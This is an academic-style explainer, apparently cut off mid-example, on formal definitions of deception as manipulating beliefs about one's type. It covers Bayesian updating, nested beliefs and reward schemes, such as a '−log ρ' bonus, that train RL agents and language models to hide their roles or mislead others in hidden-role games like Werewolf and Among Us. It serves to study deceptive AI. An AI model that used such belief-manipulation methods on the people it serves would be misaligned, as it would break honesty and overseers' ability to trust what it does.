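# Deception as manipulation of beliefs about one's own type: formal definitions using nested beliefs

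## Types, Bayesian updating and beliefs about beliefs

To deceive someone, in the everyday sense, is to cause them to believe something false. In one kind of deception, the deceiver acts so that another agent, the target, forms a less accurate belief about what the deceiver wants, what it knows, how capable it is or how it reasons. Game theorists call this private information the deceiver's *type*, and several definitions from game theory, artificial intelligence and philosophy treat deception as the manipulation of other agents' beliefs about it.

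In pool hustling, a strong player borrows a cheap house cue, plays a few games for small stakes, deliberately misses some easy shots and loses a little money. He then proposes a much larger bet, and a stranger accepts. The hustler may not have said anything false, but he had to predict how the stranger would interpret the missed shots and respond to them. A stranger who ignored the shots would learn nothing from them, and one who had met hustlers before might conclude that the player was strong. The philosopher Dennett similarly observes in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) that poker bluffs are wasted on stupid players because they never notice them, and that the victim has to be "quite smart, but not quite smart enough".

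### Types, and what actions reveal about them

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, introduced types to deal with games whose players do not know some of the relevant facts. His example is two firms competing on price. Neither firm knows the other's costs or finances, or how much the other has found out about its own. Harsanyi put everything private about a player into a list, the "attribute vector", and called each possible version of the list a type. He then imagined a lottery, held before the game starts, that draws each player from a population of possible types. Every player knows the odds of the lottery but sees only its own draw.

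In the pool hall, the hustler's type is his skill. The stranger cannot see it, but may know roughly how common strong players are.

In Harsanyi's definition, a player's type also includes the player's beliefs about everyone else. Two firms with identical costs are therefore of different types if only one has seen its rival's accounts. Defining types this way later makes long chains of beliefs about beliefs manageable.

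An observer who cannot see a type can still infer it from behaviour, provided he has some view of each type's *policy*, meaning the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose one visitor in five is strong. That is the stranger's *prior*, 20%. Suppose also that a strong player who is trying misses an easy shot 5% of the time and a weak player 40% of the time. Now the visitor misses one. Out of 100 visitors, the 20 strong ones would produce one miss and the 80 weak ones would produce 32. Only one miss in 33 comes from a strong player, so the *posterior*, the probability after the observation, is about 3%. Bayes' rule is the same calculation in symbols:

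P(strong | miss) = P(miss | strong) × P(strong) / P(miss) = 0.05 × 0.20 / 0.33 ≈ 0.03

The observation multiplies the probability of the hypothesis by the ratio P(miss | strong) / P(miss), here about 0.15. This ratio is called the *Bayes factor*, and a factor below one makes the hypothesis less likely.

The stranger got the arithmetic right and still ended up badly wrong, because the 5% does not describe this player, who misses on purpose. Everything turns on the policy that the stranger attributes to strong players:

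| What the stranger assumes about strong players | Chance that one misses | Posterior for "strong" after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| They always try their best | 5% | 3% |
| They imitate weak players exactly | 40% | 20% |
| They overdo the imitation | 60% | 27% |

In the last row, a miss is evidence of strength. To predict the effect of his miss, a hustler therefore has to know which row the stranger is in, and that depends on the stranger's beliefs.

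### Orders of belief

The player is strong, but the stranger believes that the player is weak. This is a *first-order* belief because it is about the world. The player believes that the stranger believes the player is weak, which is a *second-order* belief because it is about another agent's belief. If the stranger believes that the player believes that the stranger believes the player is weak, the stranger's belief is third-order, and each further "believes that" adds one to the order. *ToMATO* (2025), a test of how well language models track mental states, uses the same numbering.

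Like any other belief, a second-order belief can be false. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) describes a story that the psychologists Perner and Wimmer built around such a belief in 1985. John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park, and the seller tells them he will stay there. After Mary goes home, the seller tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way there, he meets Mary and tells her too, but John does not know this. When children are asked where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream, the correct answer is the park, because John wrongly believes that she thinks the van is still there. Perner and Wimmer found that children of six and seven could answer such questions.

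Predicting another agent's action can require only a first-order belief. If the hustler knows that this stranger bets on anything after a third beer, he can predict the bet without any belief about what the stranger thinks of him. To deliberately change the stranger's belief about him, the hustler needs a second-order belief, because he must represent the stranger's belief and work out how a miss will change it.

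Suspicion can add further orders of belief. A stranger who suspects that the player is managing his impressions has a third-order belief, and a hustler who foresees this suspicion has a fourth-order one. But the stranger may instead have heard that some strong players miss on purpose, and count "hustler" as one of the types a visitor might be. His suspicion is then a first-order belief about a type, and the hustler needs only a second-order belief to foresee it. The order of belief that a deception requires therefore depends partly on how we describe the types.

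It is also hard to tell from behaviour how many layers of belief are involved. Dennett reports a letter from a man whose dog was allowed to sleep in only one chair, the one he was sitting in. The dog whimpered at him without success, then scratched at the front door. When he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. Dennett's first reading is that the dog intended her master to believe that she wanted to go out. He calls this a third-order intention because he counts intending and wanting as layers too; counting only beliefs about beliefs, it is second-order. He then gives the sceptical reply that the dog may just have learned that scratching makes her master walk to the door, in which case she could predict his movement without any idea of what he believed.

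On Dennett's account, a trick that past training could not explain, such as running to the window and growling at nothing, would distinguish the two readings. The letter describes no such trick, and it is one anecdote. A successful deception alone therefore does not justify inferring a belief about beliefs.

### Endless chains and short ones

Before Harsanyi, this endless chain of expectations was a serious obstacle. What the first player should do depends on what he expects the second player's payoffs to be, on what he thinks the second player expects the first player's payoffs to be, and so on without limit. Each higher-order expectation is a probability distribution over all the distributions that the other player might hold one order below. Harsanyi thought any model of this form would be "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

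His way out was to let the types carry the beliefs. Suppose rumours about good players sometimes reach the stranger, and that 100 evenings at the pool hall divide up like this:

| | Stranger has heard a rumour | Stranger has heard nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Player is strong | 10 | 10 |
| Player is weak | 10 | 70 |

Both men know the table. The player also knows his row, and the stranger knows his column. Their first-order beliefs follow from this. For example, a stranger who has heard a rumour gives "strong" a probability of 10 in 20, or 50%, while one who has heard nothing gives it 10 in 80, or 12.5%. A strong player's row gives even odds on each kind of stranger, so his second-order belief is that the stranger's figure for him is equally likely to be 50% or 12.5%. The stranger who has heard the rumour can go a step further and reason about what the player believes. If the player is strong,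 he thinks there is a 50% chance that the rumour got out; if he is weak, he thinks the chance is 12.5%. Beliefs at every higher order can be calculated from the same four numbers in the table.

In 1985 the mathematicians Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a "universal type space", which contains every infinite hierarchy of beliefs whose levels do not contradict one another. Representing these hierarchies as types therefore loses nothing in principle. The shared table is a more restrictive assumption. For most of his paper Harsanyi supposes that all the players' beliefs derive from one probability distribution that everyone knows. He deals separately with players whose beliefs do not fit a single distribution, and real targets of deception may well be among them.

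The other approach limits the chain of beliefs about beliefs to a finite number of levels. An agent at the lowest level models nobody, such as a player who just shoots as well as he can. A stranger at the next level judges skill from shots and assumes that everyone is trying. The hustler is one level higher and misses on purpose because he expects that judgement, while the veteran above him treats a miss as a warning. Level-k reasoning, in which each agent assumes that its opponents reason exactly one step less than it does, is one version of this approach. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) limit their artificial players to second-order beliefs, citing earlier findings that deeper recursion brings limited benefit.

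Finite models are easier to compute and can represent a target who is wrong about the deceiver's entire strategy. But the modeller has to choose the bottom agent, and the behaviour of every agent above depends on that choice. An agent at any given depth also has no defence against one that reasons a step deeper.

### Equilibrium and pooling

Game theorists usually analyse games with hidden types by looking for a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies and beliefs that meets two conditions. Each player's strategy must be the best available response to the others, given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The rule does not apply after an action that no type ever takes, because the calculation would divide by zero, so the definition does not restrict beliefs there. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium,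 the target knows the deceiver's policy and is uncertain only about the deceiver's type.

*Pooling* means that different types act alike, so an observer learns nothing about type from the action. Suppose the bet is $100 at even odds, and a strong visitor beats the stranger nine times in ten, while a weak one beats him three times in ten. Both types want the bet, the weak ones because they enjoy a game more than they mind losing. A visitor can bring an expensive cue or borrow a house cue. If every visitor borrows a house cue, seeing one leaves the stranger at his prior of 20% that the visitor is strong. He expects to win 58% of the time, so he accepts. If he would take an expensive cue as a sign of strength and decline (any probability of "strong" above one third is enough), neither type has a reason to bring one, so pooling on the house cue is an equilibrium.

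The stranger gains $16 a game on average. He knows that strong players use house cues to hide their skill, and in one game out of five he faces such a player and loses $80 on average. The definitions differ on whether that player has deceived him, and the differences result from three choices.

### Three choices in a definition

One question is whether deception depends on the deceiver's model of the target or on the target's actual beliefs. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, holds that deception, unlike lying, needs a "theory of mind", meaning a model of how the audience interprets one's behaviour. Informally, he calls behaviour deceptive if it leads to worse beliefs according to the deceiver's model of the target. Suppose the hustler thinks the veteran is naive and misses an easy shot in front of him. By the hustler's model, the veteran's belief should now be 3%, but it has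 actually risen from 20% to 27%, closer to the truth. This was deception if the deceiver's model counts, but a failed attempt if the target's actual belief does.

A definition of deception must also specify how wrong the target's belief has to become, and compared with what. Sobel compares the belief with what another available action would have produced. He rejects two simpler standards, because requiring the target to rule out the truth would make deception very rare, while counting every belief short of certainty in the truth would make it nearly universal. Suppose the hustler keeps a championship medal in his pocket, and the stranger reads nothing into his silence. The stranger's credence in the truth stays at 20%, but seeing the medal would have raised it to nearly 100%, so the silence is deceptive by Sobel's standard. A definition that compares the posterior with the prior would not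 count it as deceptive, since the Bayes factor is exactly one.

The last choice is whether the deceiver must intend to deceive. Some low-nesting birds feign a broken wing and lure predators away from the nest. The predator takes the bird for an easy catch, which is clearly a false belief about the bird's type. Dennett notes that every bird of the species does this, sometimes in the wrong circumstances, and presumably without reasoning about it. He is still willing to attribute to the bird a desire to mislead, because the usefulness of misleading predators explains why the behaviour evolved. Someone who requires the deceiver itself to plan the deception will say that the bird does not deceive, even when the predator follows it away from the nest.

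## Hiding one's role in a team game: Bayesian belief manipulation

A program that learns by trial and error can learn deception for its own sake only if deception earns it a numerical reward. Aitchison and colleagues defined such a reward in a model they called Bayesian belief manipulation. The deceiver gets a bonus for every action that should make another player less confident of the deceiver's true role. To calculate the bonus, the deceiver has to estimate what the other player believes about it and what that player thinks the deceiver has seen.

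### The soldier who can see the general

They built a game for the model, Rescue the General. Blue soldiers try to find and rescue a general, red soldiers try to kill him first, and green soldiers only want to harvest trees. Each soldier sees only the part of the shared map around it, and its team is hidden from the other soldiers. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, later tested the model in a version with one red, one green and four blue soldiers on a 32-by-32 grid. In that version, a soldier can move, shoot in one of four directions, or interact with whatever is next to it.

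Suppose a red soldier can see the general and a blue soldier is watching. If blue knows that the other soldier can see the general, a shot gives red away, because hardly anyone but a red soldier would fire then. If blue thinks the general is out of the other soldier's sight, the same shot looks like one of the stray shots that soldiers on every team occasionally fire. The danger of shooting therefore depends on what blue thinks red can see, which red has to estimate.

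### From Bayes' rule to a reward

Call the deceiver i and the target j. A soldier's history h is everything it has observed so far, and π(a | h, z) is the probability that a soldier with history h and role z takes action a. If the target knew the deceiver's history hᵢ, it could use Bayes' rule as the stranger in the pool hall did. Its posterior for the deceiver's true role, z₀, would be

Pⱼ(z₀ | a) = Pⱼ(z₀) × π(a | hᵢ, z₀) / Σ π(a | hᵢ, z) Pⱼ(z)

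where the sum runs over all the roles z.

But the target was not standing where the deceiver stood. It has to guess what the deceiver has observed, and its guess is hⱼᵢ. The deceiver cannot see this guess either, so it uses its own estimate of the guess, hᵢⱼᵢ, which is what i thinks that j thinks that i has observed. For the same reason it replaces the target's prior Pⱼ with an estimate, Pᵢⱼ. With both replacements, the Bayes factor is

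ρ = π(a | hᵢⱼᵢ, z₀) / Σ π(a | hᵢⱼᵢ, z) Pᵢⱼ(z)

and the deceiver's bonus for the action is −log ρ. The bonus is positive if ρ is below one and turns into a penalty if ρ is above one.

Reconstructing a whole history from another player's point of view is a lot of work when only a few action probabilities are needed, so Aitchison and colleagues trained part of the deceiver's neural network to predict those probabilities directly.

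Bayes factors multiply from one action to the next, so their logarithms add. If the deceiver tracks the target's belief by the same rule, its bonuses over a whole game sum to the logarithm of the ratio of the target's initial probability for the true role to its final one. A soldier that first makes itself look innocent and then gives itself away completely gains nothing from the first part, except that learning programs usually give slightly more weight to early rewards.

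Aitchison and colleagues describe the model as second-order, although the history estimate has a triple index. The deceiver wants to change the target's belief about the deceiver's role, and "i believes that j believes that i is blue" is a second-order belief. The history estimate has three layers because the target's conclusion about the role depends on what the target thinks the deceiver has seen. The innermost layer is a record of observations, which is a fact about the world, so the target's guess about that record is a first-order belief and the deceiver's estimate of the guess is second-order. Counting seeing as a kind of believing would give three orders, much as Dennett reached three with the dog by counting wanting. Aitchison and colleagues stop at the second order, citing experiments by de Weerd and others.

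For ρ to match what really happens to the target's belief, three assumptions have to hold:

- The target sees the action.
- The target knows how soldiers of each role behave, so that its π is the right one.
- The target updates by Bayes' rule.

A blue soldier that was looking the other way, or that thinks red soldiers never go near trees, will form a different belief from the one the deceiver calculated. The second assumption is strong. Aitchison and colleagues say the closest earlier work is a theory by the economists Ettinger and Jehiel, in which the target has only a coarse idea of how each type behaves.

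Outside games, the model's assumptions may seldom all hold at once. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) propose four risk levels for research on deception, based on laboratory biosafety levels, and put this model in the lowest. They think it has almost no validity outside its own setting because it requires fixed roles, separate and visible actions, and opponents who use Bayesian reasoning.

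### Three actions and their price

In the six-player game, the five soldiers other than a given blue soldier are one red, one green and three blue. When the blue soldier looks at one of them, it should therefore start with a probability of 0.2 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.6 for blue. Suppose the soldier it is looking at is red. The action probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Action, and what blue knows | Probability if red / green / blue | ρ | Blue's posterior for red | Bonus, −log ρ |
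|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots; blue knows the soldier sees the general | 0.6 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 4.4 | 0.88 | −1.48 |
| Shoots; blue does not know this | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Walks to the trees | 0.1 / 0.7 / 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.09 | +0.79 |

For the shot taken in full knowledge, the overall probability of shooting is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.136. Dividing 0.6 by 0.136 gives a Bayes factor of about 4.4, which raises the probability that blue assigns to red from 0.2 to 0.88.

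When blue does not know that the soldier sees the general, only hᵢⱼᵢ has changed. Red has the same view and fires the same shot, but blue imagines a situation in which soldiers of every role are equally likely to fire. Blue therefore learns nothing about the soldier's role from the shot, so red loses nothing by firing.

Walking to the trees avoids suspicion and leads blue to think it is probably looking at a harvester, as blue's probability for green rises from 0.2 to 0.64. The walk also protects red later. If red then shoots in front of a blue soldier who knows what it can see, blue's probability for red ends up at 0.61, instead of 0.88 without the walk.

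Going to the trees disguises red less well the more often red does it, because the target is assumed to know red's policy. If red goes there 25% of the time, it does so exactly as often as the average soldier, and ρ is 1. If red copies green and goes 70% of the time, ρ is about 2.1 and blue's probability that the soldier is red rises to 0.41. Most of the soldiers are blue, and blue soldiers rarely go to the trees, so a soldier seen there is suspicious even if it behaves just like a green one. No policy lowers the target's belief in the truth on average when the target is right about the deceiver's policy and history. The next section discusses this limit.

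Red's estimate can also be wrong. Suppose blue knows about the general but red thinks it doesn't. Red then calculates a ρ of 1 and shoots, and blue's probability jumps to 0.88. The bonus depends on red's calculation, so red is not penalized for exposing itself. The opposite mistake would make red pass up a safe shot. As in Sobel's informal account, the deceiver's own model of the target is what matters.

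### What red and green learned

Aitchison and colleagues compared two groups of soldiers and trained each group four times from scratch. In one group, red received its ordinary game score plus 0.5 times the bonus. The other group trained on the game score alone. Blue and green never received a bonus. With this weighting, the three actions in the table would be worth −0.74, 0 and +0.39 to red.

They then measured how much probability the blue soldiers gave to the true roles of the others. The average was 0.617 in games against the deceptive opponents and 0.707 in the other group. Guessing from the number of soldiers on each team would have scored 0.659, according to the paper, so blue did worse than this guess only against the deceptive opponents. These are geometric averages, which give heavy weight to confident mistakes. For example, the geometric average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.3, while the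 ordinary average is 0.5.

The effect is in the direction the model predicts, but four runs is a small sample. The confidence intervals (±0.08 for the deceptive group and ±0.07 for the other) overlap, and both contain 0.659, so blue may have been no better or worse than the simple guess in either group.

Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21 with the bonus. The bonus did not guarantee this improvement, because a soldier could mislead everyone about its role and still never get near the general. Red still did badly overall, with an average score far below zero.

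Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Green did, even though it was never rewarded for misleading anyone, so the ordinary score was apparently enough incentive in green's role.

Learning such behaviour from results alone seems to be difficult more generally. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained language models on several hidden-role games. In Werewolf, villagers try to vote out the wolves hidden among them; in Avalon, hidden traitors try to sabotage a team's missions. When only winning earned a reward, training was erratic. The average reward in Werewolf, on a scale from 0 to 1, climbed to about 0.88 and then fell to about 0.38. In Avalon it rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single win or loss depends on many things besides what the player did, including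 other players' mistakes. A player can lie well and still lose, so the result does not show whether a particular lie helped.

Rewards for particular social effects worked better. The models learned to steer votes when the reward measured whether other players' votes had moved as intended. With rewards for reading roles and influencing others, win rates in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10% to 95% or more. But that policy controlled the villagers, who have no guilty role to hide. The result therefore supports rewarding intermediate steps, as Aitchison and colleagues did, but does not test rewards for deception.

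### When the bonus gets in the way

Sane and colleagues tested the bonus, and it did worse than no bonus in all three of their games. In Rescue the General, red won 4.7% of the time with the bonus and 10.1% without it. In a five-player version of Avalon, the figures were 24.3% with it and 34.3% without. In the third game, where players collect coins, the average return was −5.31 with the bonus and −4.96 without.

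None of these differences is much larger than its standard error, so none is convincing on its own, but all three go in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect. They fit poorly with the higher scores that Aitchison and colleagues reported, though those scores came from only four runs per group. Together, the two sets of experiments don't settle whether the bonus helps red at all.

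Sane and colleagues regard the outcome as evidence that the bonus is badly designed. They call it myopic because it scores each action separately, and they argue that a soldier that avoids every revealing action behaves so cautiously that the others notice. The win rates alone do not show that this happened. The term "myopic" is also not quite fair, because a learning program tries to maximise its total reward, and the bonuses over a game add up to the overall change in the target's belief.

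Their other, stronger objection is that the bonus fixes in advance which way beliefs should move. Killing the general in plain sight may win the game for red, but the bonus penalises that shot more than a harmless one. A traitor in Avalon may want the loyal players to trust it and the other traitor to recognise it, but the bonus penalises recognition by either.

Sane and colleagues propose an alternative in which the program learns from experience which beliefs in the other players tend to go with winning. It then uses the same Bayesian update to calculate how its actions would shift those beliefs over the next few steps, and adjusts its policy towards producing the useful beliefs. Whether it hides or advertises its role depends on the game. In Rescue the General, this method raised red's win rate to 20.5% when the program looked three steps ahead, with a standard error of almost 14 percentage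 points. When it looked five steps ahead, the win rate fell to 6.6%.

Sane and colleagues attribute the fall to errors in the deceiver's model of the target, which accumulate as the deceiver looks further ahead. They prove that if the logarithms of the estimated action probabilities are off by at most ε at each step, the error in the estimated belief after k steps, summed over all the roles, is at most 2kε.

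The same experiments give some evidence on whether the triple index is useful. A simpler program can use its own view in place of hᵢⱼᵢ, which assumes that the target knows everything the deceiver has seen. In the example of the shot, a soldier using this shortcut would always expect a Bayes factor of 4.4 and would never notice that it could fire safely. In Avalon, Sane and colleagues compared the shortcut with a learned estimate of what each observer thinks the agent can see. Looking one step ahead, the program won 55.7% of its games with the learned estimate and 36.3% with the shortcut. Looking three steps ahead, it won 50.7% and 42.3%. The standard errors are again large, but the estimate seems to help, at least in a game where different observers know different things.

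### Reading the target's belief directly

During training, the programmers have access to every player, so the deceiver does not really need to estimate the target's belief. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this access in a version of Among Us, a game in which a crew must find the imposter killing its members. Between messages in a discussion, their program asks the living crewmates whom they would vote for. The answers do not affect the game, but they show how much probability each crewmate gives to the true imposter. The imposter gets a reward when the sum of these probabilities falls after its message.

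This reward has a similar aim to −log ρ, but it depends on what the targets actually believe. An imposter that miscalculates and exposes itself loses reward, whereas the red soldier that misjudged blue did not. The imposter also doesn't need to estimate anyone's beliefs explicitly, because the reward already reflects them.

The two rewards also differ at small probabilities. The imposter gains 0.11 when a target's belief in the truth falls from 20% to 9%, but only 0.011 when it falls from 2% to 0.9%. The logarithmic bonus is about 0.8 in both cases, so a soldier can keep earning it by reducing a suspicion that was already too small to matter. That could contribute to the excessive caution Sane and colleagues describe, although nobody has tested this.

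The imposters learned to talk like crewmates and to accuse someone else when accused, which sometimes deceived the crewmates. The crew still won between 51% and 56% of games after several rounds in which each side trained against the other.

Crewmates also lied, often making up evidence against the real imposter because it was the most convincing thing to say. Such a lie moves the others' belief about who the imposter is towards the truth, so the crewmates' training rewarded it. A measure based only on the final belief about a role cannot distinguish made-up evidence from real evidence if both point to the right player.

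### Concealment without a model of the observer

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used no target in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*. In their set-up, Alice knows which of two goals brings a reward in the current game, and Bob has to work it out by watching her. Alice trains alone, without a model of Bob, and receives a penalty for behaving differently depending on her goal.

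The penalty is proportional to the *mutual information* between her goal and her actions, a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For a goal g, a situation s and an action a, it is

I = average of log [ π(a | s, g) / π₀(a | s) ]

where π₀ is Alice's average policy over all goals, weighted by how often each goal occurs. The fraction in the brackets is ρ with two substitutions. Alice's real situation takes the place of hᵢⱼᵢ, and the known frequencies of the goals take the place of the target's current belief. Strouse and colleagues therefore penalise the average of log ρ for an imaginary observer who sees exactly what Alice sees and starts each time from the same prior.

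When the mutual information is zero, Alice acts the same way whatever her goal, and no observer can guess it better than chance by watching her actions. Mutual information cannot be negative, so she cannot lower the penalty any further by misleading Bob. If she always set off towards the wrong goal, her first step would reveal the right one to anyone who knew her habits, and the penalty would be as high as if she had walked straight to it.

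In a five-by-five grid with the two goals in the top corners, an Alice trained to hide her goal walked straight up and turned left or right as late as she could without lengthening her path. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal than he did with an Alice trained to share her intentions. In a second game, Alice needed a key for the right door but could instead take a detour to fetch a master key that opened both. When she had no reason to hide anything, she took the shortest path, and Bob reached the door before her or at the same time in nearly every game. When trained to hide her goal, she took the detour about half the time, and Bob caught up with her in far fewer than half of the games. Hiding her goal meant giving up some reward in training, and it helped her only once she had a competitor.

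The method works against observers Alice has never met, but for the same reason it cannot exploit what a particular observer does not know. A red soldier trained this way would hesitate to shoot even when blue does not know that the general is in view, because the shot would be revealing to an observer who could see what red sees.

Aitchison and colleagues' bonus rewards both concealment and false belief. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) cites their work under simulation, which it treats as a more active strategy than concealing the real goal. In simulation, an agent acts as if it were pursuing a goal it does not have, and walking to the trees fits this description. But −log ρ depends only on the probability the target assigns to the true role, so the bonus also rewards making the target less sure. Suppose that blue is 88% sure the soldier is red, and some action brings this down to 50%.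 Red earns a bonus of 0.57, although blue has only become unsure and is still closer to the truth than at the start of the game.

An action that leaves the belief unchanged earns a bonus of 0, even if another action would have revealed the truth. Under Sobel's definition, which compares an action with the other available actions, the shot that gives blue no information could still be deceptive. The difference is smaller in training, because a program that can choose between a bonus of 0 and a penalty of 1.48 will learn to prefer the 0. The model therefore still encourages uninformative actions.

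### A belief model that the soldier never consults

After training, Aitchison and colleagues discard the part of the network that models beliefs. The red soldier then chooses its actions from its own history and role. Thousands of bonuses based on an estimate of blue's beliefs shaped its policy, but it no longer calculates that estimate when deciding whether to shoot.

This puts the soldier between the pool hustler, who thinks about what the stranger will conclude, and Dennett's bird, which feigns a broken wing, presumably without thinking about what the predator will conclude. Nothing in the bird's evolution represented a predator's beliefs, whereas the training program that shaped the soldier's behavior represented the target's belief at each action.

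The red soldier may still keep track of something like blue's belief. Whether a shot was penalised in training depended on what blue could know about red's view, so a network that represented this would have done better. Red's score and blue's accuracy can't show whether the soldier tracks blue's belief, because a set of well-chosen habits could produce both. Dennett's test for the dog suggests placing a blue soldier where it can tell what red sees, in an arrangement that never came up in training, and checking whether red holds its fire.

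The program of Sane and colleagues also uses estimates of other players' beliefs to improve its policy, but the policy itself takes only the agent's own observation and role as input. *MultiMind* (2025), a system that plays Werewolf, instead keeps a running estimate of how strongly each player suspects every other player, including *MultiMind*, and searches possible statements for one that will limit suspicion of itself. Without this estimate, it would have to choose its next statement in some other way, whereas the red soldier already plays without its belief model. A definition that requires the deceiver to predict, when it acts, how the target will interpret the action clearly covers *MultiMind*. It covers the red soldier only if the soldier's network makes that prediction internally, or if the training program counts as part of the deceiver.

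## Deceiving someone who knows your strategy

Aitchison and colleagues assume that the target knows how soldiers of every role behave and is uncertain only about the role of the soldier in front of it. Such a target can still be misled on a particular occasion, as happens in a small bluffing game. But its belief in the truth cannot weaken on average, which limits what a reward such as −log ρ can achieve.

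### A bluff that the target expects

Two players, a bettor and a target, each put $1 into a pot. The bettor looks at a card that is equally likely to be strong or weak. He can pass, which gives the pot to the target, or bet another dollar. If he bets, the target can fold and lose his dollar or call by adding a second one. If the target calls, the bettor wins the pot with a strong card and loses it with a weak one. *Stripped-Down Poker* (Reiley, Urbancic and Walker, 2008) uses a game like this to teach signalling, bluffing and Bayes' rule.

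Suppose the bettor always bets with a strong card and bets one time in three with a weak one, and the target knows this. In 60 deals, 30 strong and 30 weak, the bettor bets with all 30 strong cards and 10 of the weak ones, and passes with the other 20. A bet therefore lowers the target's probability that the card is weak from 0.5 to 10/40, or 0.25, and a pass raises it to 1.

The bluffing rate of one in three comes from the stakes. When the probability of a bluff is 0.25, calling wins $2 a quarter of the time and loses $2 otherwise, an average loss of $1, the same as folding. The target would always fold if bluffs were rarer and always call if they were more common. If the target calls two bets in three, a bettor with a weak card loses $1 on average whether he bluffs or passes. Neither player can then do better by changing his strategy, so this is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

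The bettor wins 33 cents a game on average. He would win nothing if the cards were face up, because the target would fold whenever the bettor's card was strong and take the pot whenever it was weak.

### Why belief in the truth rises on average

Over all 60 deals, the target's belief in "weak" averages exactly 0.5, since it is 0.25 after each of the 40 bets and 1 after each of the 20 passes. Over the 30 deals in which the card really is weak, the belief averages 0.75, since 10 of them leave it at 0.25 and 20 leave it at 1. A bettor with a weak card who follows this policy therefore makes the target more confident of the truth on average, even though each bluff makes the target less confident of it.

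Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that this happens with any number of types and any policies, as long as the target knows the policies and updates by Bayes' rule. They also prove a stronger version for the logarithm of the belief. They credit the result to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965 and attributed it to Alan Turing. None of the economists and statisticians they asked said they already knew the version for the belief itself.

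The proof of the stronger version is short. Let z₀ be the true type, P(z₀) its prior and π(a | z₀) the probability that it takes action a. Let λ(a) be the probability that the target gives the action before seeing it, which is the average of all the types' policies weighted by their priors. Bayes' rule in logarithms is

log P(z₀ | a) = log P(z₀) + log [ π(a | z₀) / λ(a) ]

Now average both sides over the actions that the true type takes, as often as it takes them:

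average log posterior = log prior + Σ π(a | z₀) log [ π(a | z₀) / λ(a) ]

The sum at the end is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It compares how the true type behaves with how the target expects an unknown player to behave. We still need to show that it is never negative.

The graph of the logarithm bends downwards, so an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. With the fraction turned upside down, this gives

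Σ π(a | z₀) log [ λ(a) / π(a | z₀) ] ≤ log Σ π(a | z₀) × λ(a) / π(a | z₀) = log Σ λ(a) ≤ log 1 = 0

where the sums run over the actions that the true type sometimes takes. Turning the fraction the right way up again changes the sign, so the divergence is at least zero, and the average log posterior is at least the log prior. The two are equal only if the true type takes every action exactly as often as the target expects from an unknown player. For the weak card, the divergence is ⅓ log 0.5 + ⅔ log 2, or about 0.23.

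Even when the theorem holds, the target can be misled most of the time. Francetich and Kreps give the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded to show a five 20% of the time. If it is loaded, there is an 80% chance that the next throw will not be a five, which would lower her belief that the die is loaded to 9.6%. A five would raise it to 11.8%, just enough to bring the average above 10%.

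A deceiver with a known policy faces the same trade-off between how often it misleads and how far. If the bettor bluffs with nine weak cards in ten, each bluff lowers the target's belief in the truth only from 0.5 to 0.47. To lower it to 0.05, he can bluff with no more than one weak card in 19. Francetich and Kreps also derive a limit that holds however many actions the target sees. The chance that belief in the truth is below a level ε is at most log(prior) / log(ε). For a fall from 0.5 to below 0.05, this limit is 23%, much looser than the one in 19 (about 5%) in the bluffing game.

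### What this means for the deception bonus

If the target is right about the policies and about what the deceiver has seen, the fraction π(a | z₀) / λ(a) is the Bayes factor ρ from the hidden-role model. The average of −log ρ is then minus the divergence, so the expected bonus cannot be positive. In the bluffing game, a bettor with a weak card gets a bonus of 0.69 if he bluffs and −0.69 if he passes. He passes twice as often as he bluffs, so his average bonus is −0.23.

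The best he can do is zero, by betting with every weak card so that a bet reveals nothing. Training with the bonus also leads towards this strategy. As long as the target expects some weak cards to pass, a bet earns a positive bonus, so the program learns to bet more. As the target's expectations catch up, the bonus for betting shrinks towards zero. Against a well-informed target, rewarding deception therefore works like Strouse and colleagues' penalty for revealing a goal.

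In this game, the strategy that earns the maximum bonus also reduces the bettor's average winnings from 33 cents to zero. When the bettor bets with every card, the target's belief stays at 0.5, and the target calls every time because calling breaks even and folding costs $1.

The theorem also helps interpret the results of the soldiers' game. In early tests, Aitchison and colleagues found that the bonus made up roughly a quarter of the deceptive agents' reward. If that was a net gain, the targets red imagined must have been wrong about red's policy or about what red had seen.

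The blue soldiers' accuracy is measured by a geometric average, which depends on the average logarithm. Blue soldiers who knew every policy and reasoned correctly would therefore do at least as well, over many games, as a guess based on the number of soldiers on each team. Blue did worse than this against the deceptive opponents. The gap could be chance, but if it is reliable, blue had a mistaken model of its opponents or was not updating by Bayes' rule. The second is quite possible, since Aitchison and colleagues say that their agents do not explicitly use Bayesian updates.

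### A target with the wrong strategy in mind

Suppose instead that the target thinks weak cards produce a bet only 5% of the time, when in fact the bettor bets with all of them. After a bet, the target's belief in "weak" is

0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.05

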